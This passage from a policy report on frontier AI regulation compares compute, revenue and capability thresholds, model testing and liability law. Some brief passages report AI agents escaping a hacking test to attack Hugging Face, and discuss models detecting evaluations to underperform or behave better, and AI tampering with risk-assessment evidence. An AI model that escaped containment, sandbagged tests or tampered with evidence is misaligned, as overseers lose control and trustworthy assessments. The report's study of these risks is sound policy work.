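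The sponsors' June discussion draft defined a large developer by gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. The July bill requires much less revenue but also requires large spending, so it is more likely to cover a well-funded laboratory that has only begun to sell its products.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials must set them to cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and must take better algorithms into account. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the power as calibrated "to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold can't bring in any developer that was exempt. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for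 a given ability. A 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency would cut that compute to about a ninth by the first review, due within two years. Officials could then conclude that the threshold was missing dangerous models and still have no power to lower it.

### Four invented companies

The combinations matter more than the individual numbers. The companies below are invented, and each one's revenue and spending have stayed the same for at least three years.

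| Company | Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI spending | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $60 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| Software company | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $150 million | Covered | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product | 5 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Covered | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
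| Efficient leading laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $12 billion | Covered | Exempt |

The FRONTIER Act requires an audit only if a company meets both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory funded by investors, with no product to sell, avoids the audit however dangerous its model is. California's revenue test leaves the same gap. Anthropic's framework covers such a laboratory because meeting either test is enough.

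Omitting an efficient laboratory is more worrying. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company whose models all stayed below that figure could lead the field and have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. A threshold of 10^25 makes this less likely, but it also covers companies like the one that sells software.

### Would startups have to comply?

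David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has been the best-known critic of the 10^25 figure. In August he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). When the draft bill leaked, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

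Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold is about 100 times too low for a rule about the frontier, because leading models take about 10^27 operations. He also argued that the costs would fall most heavily on small firms, which would help the large laboratories compete against them.

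The framework exempts a company with $20 million in revenue and $60 million in spending even if it trains a model with 10^27 operations, which answers the claim about today's startups. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* likewise describes the rules as aimed at the top of the industry rather than the whole of it. The same answer applies to the draft bill if a company has no duties under it until it meets both tests. If the draft instead followed California, where passing the compute threshold alone triggers some duties, startups that trained large models would have those duties.

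"Eventually" is the stronger part of Sacks's objection. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the cost of 10^25 operations was about $7 million, and the price of computation keeps falling. In a few years almost any sizeable AI company that trains its own models could meet the compute test, and only the financial tests would limit which companies the rule covers. The financial thresholds rise with inflation but not with the growth of the industry. A startup whose AI revenue doubled every year would go from $20 million to $640 million in five years.

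By then, though, it would be a large company. Most of Silicon Valley also builds on models that other companies have trained. The framework doesn't settle whether adapting a model counts as developing it, so it is unclear whether the rules would apply to these businesses. If a software company with $600 million in AI revenue became a covered developer by fine-tuning a large open model, Sacks's prediction would be much closer to the truth. A bill could prevent that with a rule like the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

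The comparison with 10^27 is weaker. It may be right for the largest models, but if most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of the best models are less than ten times above Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched the leading models of its day, was below that threshold. For finding hazardous models, 10^25 is therefore not obviously too low. But it also covers many models that are no longer impressive, which is why the financial tests are needed.

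Sacks's objection would apply better to the EU's AI Act than to Anthropic's proposal. The Act also uses a 10^25 threshold but has no revenue or spending test, so the hypothetical startup would have to comply or argue for an exception.

### Criticism from the other side

AI safety advocates attacked the draft bill for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that courts would find it hard to block a dangerous model. Another complaint affects coverage, since the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

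A laboratory that has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and spends $800 million would be exempt under the framework's tests. California already requires such a laboratory to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. If a federal law with those tests also displaced the state rules for exempt companies, the laboratory would have fewer duties than it has today. A high revenue test in a federal law can therefore reduce coverage, even when the federal compute threshold is ten times lower than the state's.

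Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws. Its June framework was more cautious than the draft because Anthropic opposed overriding state law there unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

### Why the same cost weighs differently

Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. Writing a safety framework takes about the same work whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose the rules cost every developer $2 million a year, enough to employ six or seven specialists at $300,000 each. That would be 10% of revenue for a firm earning $20 million, 0.4% for one earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion.

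At Heim and Koessler's prices, $2 million adds about 29% to the cost of a training run with 10^25 operations but only about 3% to one with 10^26. A small developer can't easily pass the cost on to customers, because a larger rival can spread the same amount over far more sales.

Some compliance costs grow with the company. A company with more models has more to test, and one with more staff and data centres has more to secure. Anthropic also proposes penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue. The case for exempting small firms is therefore stronger for paperwork and yearly reviews than for duties that grow with the business.

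Large developers may also pay less than the full amount because they already do much of the work. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A newcomer would have to build these practices from scratch. This difference supports Sacks's general point that safety rules can favour established companies, but it is also the best argument for a financial test like Anthropic's.

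### How much compliance costs

No one appears to have published an estimate, with a stated method, of what a developer spends to comply with SB 53 or with the EU's duties for systemic-risk models. The $2 million above is only an example. Without such an estimate, claims that these rules are crippling or trivial can't be settled.

The closest estimates concern another part of the EU's AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), estimated the working time each requirement would take and multiplied it by labour costs. It put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used such figures to argue that a business with a turnover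 of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or 4% of that turnover. CEPS objected that many companies already have a quality management system and would not need to pay for a new one.

Their disagreement would also arise over frontier rules, because the total cost of a safety programme can be many times the extra cost that a law causes. But the amounts don't apply to frontier rules, because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes scarce experts and secure facilities, unlike documenting a hiring tool.

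The duties legislators have dropped roughly indicate which ones companies mind most. CSIS reports that New York dropped the outside evaluation requirement from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California removed a similar one from SB 53, while Illinois kept its requirement. Companies may have objected to the expense, to letting outsiders examine their models, or to both, so these changes are weak evidence about cost.

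### What an exemption does to the firms around it

The simplest argument for exempting small firms is that the fixed cost of compliance can exceed the harm the rule prevents. If a small firm would have to spend $2 million to prevent only $500,000 of harm, the rule does more damage than good. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2019) shows that this comparison is incomplete, because an exemption also affects how much firms produce and which firms enter the market. Exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption moves business to them.

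Firms that shrink to become exempt can reduce total harm, and Kaplow finds that their incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. Suppose that a firm makes 100 units, each of which does $2 of harm if the firm is regulated and $3 if it isn't, and that firms making 60 units or fewer are exempt. Shrinking from 100 regulated units to 60 unregulated ones cuts the total harm from $200 to $180, even though each unit does more harm. If regulation instead cut the harm to $1 a unit, shrinking would raise the total from $100 to $180.

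Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs don't always justify a larger exemption. When compliance is expensive, more firms stay just below the threshold. Raising the threshold lets all of them produce more without regulation, and the extra harm can outweigh the savings on compliance.

These results assume that harm grows with output. But an AI company with few sales can train a model that does enormous damage in a single incident, so its size is a poorer guide to the harm it could cause than a factory's size is. That weakens the case for any exemption based on sales, although the fixed costs are still as hard for a small firm to bear.

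### French firms with 49 employees

The best evidence that firms respond to such thresholds comes from labour law. In France, many obligations begin when a company has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found more firms just below 50 employees, and fewer above, than a smooth decline would produce.

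The economists used the shape of this gap to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and each manager compares the profit from growing with the cost of crossing the threshold. More firms stop at 49 when the rules are more expensive. They found that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

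Much of this loss comes from good firms staying too small, which a list of compliance expenses would not include. An AI threshold could cause a similar loss if it led capable developers to train weaker models or stop growing.

There is no published evidence that any AI developer has deliberately kept a training run below a legal threshold. Some Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but more efficient training could also explain this, and Anthropic has itself proposed a threshold that many of those models would probably exceed. Researchers cannot yet use the method that showed how French firms and Japanese carmakers responded to thresholds. They would need accurate compute figures for many models near a threshold, but only a few models are that close, and outside estimates are too rough to show which side some of them are on.

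The revenue test also creates a notch, though probably a narrow one. If the duties that apply above $500 million cost a company $2 million a year, and it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, they cancel the profit on $10 million of sales. A company expecting $505 million in revenue would have a reason to stay below the threshold, but one expecting $520 million would not. Higher costs would widen the notch.

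### What financial tests correct and what they miss

Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold can only remove companies from coverage. The test exempts low-revenue firms whether their large models are ordinary or dangerous, so it reduces over-coverage but increases under-coverage. Letting a company qualify by spending instead of revenue, as Anthropic's framework does, brings back some of the firms that train dangerous models. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a safety team whether or not it has customers.

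Neither test covers a newcomer that trains capable models cheaply. Such a developer may also release a model for free and earn nothing from it, so the model can spread widely while the developer stays below every financial threshold.

The definition of revenue causes errors too. The FRONTIER Act counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Accountants can check that figure easily, but for a bank or an oil company it has little to do with AI. Anthropic counts only revenue derived from AI, which is closer to the activity in question but much harder to calculate. An advertising company that uses AI to choose which ads to show could attribute almost all of its sales to AI or almost none.

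Using a 36-month total reduces the effect of a single year of unusually high spending, but a new laboratory may take a while to reach $1 billion. If it spends $50 million in its first month and increases its monthly spending by $50 million each month, the total passes $1 billion in the sixth month. At a constant $30 million a month, it takes almost three years.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

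Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules that apply mainly to companies rather than to individual models. A company's duties would depend on features of the business, such as its total spending on AI research and development, instead of on the compute used for one model. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages risk overall, as well as its individual loans.

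Regulating companies by their total spending corrects several errors of a compute threshold. A leading company's smaller, better model would no longer be exempt from reporting while its largest model was covered. Distillation and longer reasoning would not change whether the rules apply to a company, because its total spending includes the cost of the parent model and the experiments behind it. The rules could also cover security and internal use, which depend on how a company behaves across all its models.

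The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents includes any loss of control of a frontier model, without California's condition that someone dies or is injured. But OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under that clause only if a model involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If the duty applied to every model of a covered company, the training compute of the models involved would not matter.

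Anthropic's framework is already partly company-based. Once a developer is covered, its risk reports must include every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier models it uses internally. The compute threshold mainly determines whether a company is covered, and it will rarely change that outcome for a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research.

A company-based rule applies to the developer, so it doesn't cover versions of a model that other people have downloaded and changed. It would also miss a small laboratory that reproduced a dangerous capability a year or two after the leaders. And it could cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software but poses none of the catastrophic risks in question, unless the law specified which kinds of AI count. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both keep a compute threshold, which excludes most such companies.

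In a separate draft statute, Ball sets the trigger at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States. The number of users reflects how widely a company's AI has spread, which training compute and spending do not. This trigger would miss an unreleased model, such as one that escapes during testing, because it has no users yet.

A company-based rule therefore works best for the few businesses likely to develop new dangers first. Lowering the spending threshold to cover smaller developers would bring back the problem of fixed costs, because the law would cover hundreds of harmless firms to find one dangerous model. To identify that model, a regulator would need some measure of what it can do.

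## Rules triggered by tested capability

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer must add safeguards. It is a direct rule because the duty depends on what a model can do, not on how many operations were used to train it. AI companies have included such thresholds in their safety policies since 2023. Those policies have influenced legislation, but lawmakers still mostly use compute to decide which models a law covers.

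### How a capability threshold works

Whoever writes such a rule first names a hazard, such as a model that can break into company networks. They then choose a test for it and decide which result is too dangerous and what safeguards that result requires. For example, a rule could have a model try ten times to break into a simulated network. If the model succeeded at least three times, its developer would have to block hacking requests before releasing it.

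This rule has a notch, since a model that succeeds only twice escapes the duty altogether. But the incentive is mostly good. A developer that makes its model worse at hacking to avoid the duty has reduced the hazard, unless the model got worse only at the test. Using distillation to get under a compute threshold may lower the compute count without reducing the hazard.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This voluntary policy covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act, which may not apply to them.

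OpenAI defines a model's hacking capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model as High. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra, the more hazardous model, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

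Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers other hazards. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, includes these thresholds:

| Threshold | What crosses it | Part of Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one | Filters on dangerous requests; protection against theft of the model |
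| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that lets a well-funded team do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | At least the same protections, applied to more uses |
| Sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings | Systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later | Published reports on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
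| Automated AI research | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a cost within a factor of five, or that double the pace of AI progress | Records of all critical development work; outside review |

The sabotage threshold depends partly on how a model is used. A model could cross it if it helps to train its own successors, but would not if it answers questions for a shop.

Few of these thresholds can be reduced to a score. The threshold for the pace of AI progress comes closest. If compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain. Someone would still have to judge whether automation caused the speedup. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may differ greatly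 on what makes a good risk assessment. Diver's rule against pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" has the same weakness.

### Company thresholds and the law

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets a test result that triggers duties, although the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities. Capability thresholds enter the law indirectly, through company frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act. Ziosi explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a framework, and each developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit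 the Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for those practices.

Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. In the first version, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to doing the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

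OpenAI has also been changing its rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra as signs of growing risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. OpenAI accepted this considerable overhead voluntarily, so the rewriting is not evidence that it wanted weaker rules. However, the company was revising its rules just as a model approached the highest level.

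Anthropic's argument about competitors is a good reason to put capability thresholds into law, because a legal duty would also apply to the least careful developer. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, while trying to spare smaller companies.

### Three models and one simulated network

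The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, provides the clearest recent example of what a test can add. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

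Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
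|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, testing their guesses about possible weaknesses and writing or fixing software when they needed it. According to the institute, no model had worked this way on its earlier networks.

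The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders would be harder to attack.

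Switching off the safeguards is still the right way to measure the hazard, because anyone who stole the model could remove them and others might find ways around them. For similar reasons, the European Commission ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

Twelve runs are also enough to be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network, under these conditions, is above 78%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would get through 12 runs without a failure only about once in 20 tries.

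A compute threshold would probably miss this difference. All three models likely exceed 10^25 operations, in which case the AI Act presumes systemic risk for Sol and the Astra models alike. Without published compute totals, outsiders can't check whether ranking the three by compute would at least have put them in the right order.

Tests of single skills can also hide the difference between the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short network attack tasks, while Sol averaged 94%. They scored 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection.

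Small gaps like these can become large ones over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps completes the attack about 29% of the time (0.94^20), while one that succeeds at 85% completes it about 4% of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the actual gap may be smaller, but the calculation shows why a regulator should test whole attacks as well as their parts.

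In September, Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. Three months later, the institute reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every run that finished. The targets were different, so both results can be right. But the model's rating under a law would have depended heavily on which of these tests the law used.

### Biology and the trial with 153 novices

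Biological hazards are harder to test because evaluators need to find out whether a model helps a person do something in a laboratory. Running the full test would be unethical, so they have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known types of weapon. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for new types. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

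*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result counts against inferring danger from a model's knowledge alone, because a person with good instructions can still fail in the lab. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Suppose that 10% of novices would finish the tasks unaided and 20% would finish them with AI help (both figures are invented). A trial of 153 people split evenly into two groups would find a statistically significant difference only about four times in ten. If AI help raised the figure to 40%, the trial would almost certainly detect it. A null result from a trial of this size is therefore much stronger evidence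 against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5 either, because that model came out more than a year after the ones the novices used. Any laboratory trial with people will have this problem while models improve so quickly, so a regulator can get either realistic results for last year's models or rougher results for this year's.

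### Where testing fails

Unlike a compute estimate, a capability test can't be done until some version of the model exists, though developers can test earlier by using partly trained versions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The check would then happen during training, but still after the early stages.

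Testing can itself do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a hacking test. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities must therefore also require secure places to do it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, lists isolated environments as the main safeguard during research.

A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in under those conditions. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same one-in-20 standard as before. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and someone may later add better tools or more training. Developers should therefore treat a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, and repeat the test after any substantial change.

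*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, goes further and mentions the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Tests have become more realistic since then, but they go out of date quickly. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Now that both Astra models succeed almost every time, the network can still identify models this capable but can't show which of them is the most dangerous.

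The cost of a test depends mostly on its design. At the median price, 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, which even a small developer could pay. The main expense is building the network, which took five months. A public institute can spread that cost over every model it tests, but a law requiring each company to build its own network would put small firms at a disadvantage. A laboratory trial with people, by contrast, is expensive each time it is run.

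Developers often run the tests that determine how much they must spend on safeguards. OpenAI says an internal group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe to release. The company's leaders can reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers such as Irregular and the AI Security Institute reduce the conflict of interest, but only if the developer gives them full access. A developer that expects an unwelcome result can test less thoroughly, which is harder to detect than a false compute total.

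A model might also detect that it is being tested, perhaps because a network is suspiciously tidy or its instructions resemble a well-known benchmark, and then perform worse or behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic says it can't guarantee it will always be able to show that its systems are safe from sabotage, because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It adds that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and people would then have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence. Compute totals don't have this weakness, because a model's behaviour can't change how many operations went into training it.

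### A hundred models

A regulator can combine compute and capability thresholds by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and testing only the models above the compute threshold.

Suppose 10 out of 100 models are hazardous. A compute threshold selects 20 models, including 8 of the hazardous ones. A test detects 90% of hazardous models and never raises a false alarm.

| Design | Tests needed | Hazardous models regulated, on average | Hazardous models missed | Harmless models regulated |
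|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 100 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Regulate everything above the compute threshold | 0 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Test only the models above the threshold | 20 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0 |

Testing only the models above the compute threshold misses more hazardous models than either testing every model or using the threshold alone. The threshold leaves out 2 of the 10 hazardous models, and the test fails to detect an average of 0.8 of the other 8. But this approach takes a fifth as many tests as testing every model, and it spares all 12 harmless models that the threshold alone would burden.

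Whether the saving is worth it depends on how the cost of testing compares with the harm from a missed model. Above the threshold, the regulator runs about 2.8 tests for each hazardous model it finds. Below it, 80 tests find another 1.8 hazardous models, or about 44 tests for each. If testing one model costs $500,000, finding each additional hazardous model costs about $22 million. That is less than the $30 million in expected harm from a model with a 3% chance of causing $1 billion in damage.

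So with only 100 models, testing them all could easily be sensible. The case for a filter is much stronger when there are thousands of small models. If 10,000 models below the threshold included the same 2 hazardous ones, finding each would cost about $2.8 billion. Real regulators are closer to this situation, since Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biological models alone covers 1,196.

Testing only models above the compute threshold also reduces false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, testing all 100 models puts safeguards on 4.5 harmless ones on average, compared with 0.6 when only those above the threshold are tested.

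The quality of the test matters even more. If models recognise the test and the detection rate falls to 60%, testing every model finds only 6 hazardous models, and testing only those above the threshold finds 4.8. Regulating every model above the threshold still covers 8. A regulator that doubts its tests therefore has a reason to impose some duties on every model above the threshold, whatever the results. The best duties for this purpose are cheap ones that still work when a test is wrong, such as protecting a model from theft and reporting serious incidents. The regulator can save the expensive duties for models that the test identifies as hazardous.

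### Combining more than two measures

The regulator in the example could also look for the 2 hazardous models below the threshold without testing all 80 models there. Suppose a second filter picks out 10 of the 80, including one hazardous model. Testing these as well brings the total to 30 tests, which find 8.1 hazardous models on average. That is most of the hazardous models the regulator would find by testing every model, with less than a third of the tests. The second filter could select models that have many users, were trained on data about dangerous viruses, or were distilled from a model that has already failed a test.

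*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports combining measures in this way. Its expert working group, which Governor Newsom had asked for advice around the time he vetoed SB 1047, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It considered training compute most useful alongside other measures, including measures of a model's effects such as its number of users.

The working group also wanted each threshold to follow from the purpose of the rule, so public disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting could each have a different one. A count of users makes sense for a rule on incidents among the public. Compute has an advantage for outside assessment because officials can arrange the testing before training ends.

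The report's examples show why compute alone would be too narrow. Its list of frontier models in March 2025, which experts chose for their capabilities, includes DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A threshold of 10^25 training operations would probably leave out both. R1 probably took less than half that many. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would have needed some 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

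The working group advised governments to be ready to replace a metric as well as adjust its threshold. Compute is useful as a first filter mainly because thorough tests are slow and expensive. If a cheap automated test could reliably detect one hazard, such as hacking ability, a regulator could run it on every widely used model and stop using compute to screen for that hazard. A similar test for biological hazards would probably take longer to develop, because the most convincing tests still need people in a laboratory.

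## Rules triggered by harm itself

A rule triggered by harm applies only after damage occurs and charges whoever caused it, so it doesn't require a test of what a model could do. Liability law is the oldest such rule and the closest counterpart to a charge on emissions. Its main weakness in AI is that the worst accidents could cost far more than a developer can pay. Some reformers would therefore charge extra for small accidents that reveal a larger danger, and others would let the government act on the damage it expects.

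### How liability puts a price on accidents

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the usual rule and strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

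Suppose an accident involving an AI agent would do $100 million of damage (an invented figure), and the agent's developer can make the accident less likely by spending more on safety.

| Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Expected damage | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| $6 million | 3% | $3 million | $9 million |

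Spending $2 million is best. Under strict liability the developer bears the total, so it chooses $2 million without being told to by a regulator. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the courts correctly set the required level of care at $2 million, because the developer then spends that amount and owes no damages.

The two rules differ in how many agents a developer will release. If this agent would earn $5 million, releasing it isn't worthwhile, because it costs society $6 million. The developer would still release it under negligence, where it pays only the $2 million, but not under strict liability, where it pays the full $6 million. A fuel economy standard has the same flaw as negligence, because it makes cars cleaner but leaves driving too cheap.

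Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they need to know only the damage and not how much care was worth taking. Negligence can't cover precautions that courts can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that reasonable care means following well-established practices, so only strict liability rewards a developer for inventing better ones. That incentive matters more for AI than for most products, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe.

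In the United States, someone hurt by an AI system must usually prove negligence. This is difficult, according to Weil's summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, because the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and withholding the model doesn't count as one. Courts could apply strict liability by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, or legislatures could require them to.

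### When liability works better than safety rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each approach costs to run.

Under liability, whoever creates the risk decides what precautions to take, so it works best when they understand the risk better than a regulator does. AI developers usually know their own models best, but a government may know more about certain kinds of misuse, such as biological weapons, where much of the evidence is secret.

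A developer that expects to escape most lawsuits will take too little care. Suppose criminals use an AI system to cheat 10,000 people out of $200 each, and the developer is partly to blame. The total loss is $2 million, but few people will hire a lawyer over $200. If one victim in ten sued and won, the developer would pay $200,000.

Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check harmless models too. But a single case about a complicated model could be very expensive.

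Shavell finds that societies have mostly chosen sensibly, relying on liability for ordinary accidents and on safety rules for major hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), shows that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files resembles an ordinary accident, while a pandemic engineered with a model's help resembles a major hazard, mostly because those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm.

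### A trillion-dollar accident and a ten-billion-dollar company

A company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is:

**Chance of the accident × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets**

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer with $10 billion in assets and no insurance can pay at most $10 billion if the damage occurs. Under liability, it therefore expects to pay 1% of that, or $100 million, which is a hundredth of the expected harm.

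A safety measure that cost $500 million and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but it would save the developer $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. A measure that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save the developer nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point that once damages would exceed what a company can pay, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more.

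Liability deters small developers least. A company with $1 trillion in assets would expect to pay the full $10 billion, while one with $100 million would expect to pay just $1 million. The revenue tests in California's law and the federal proposals exempt many small developers. A legislature that exempts them from safety duties therefore can't rely on lawsuits instead.

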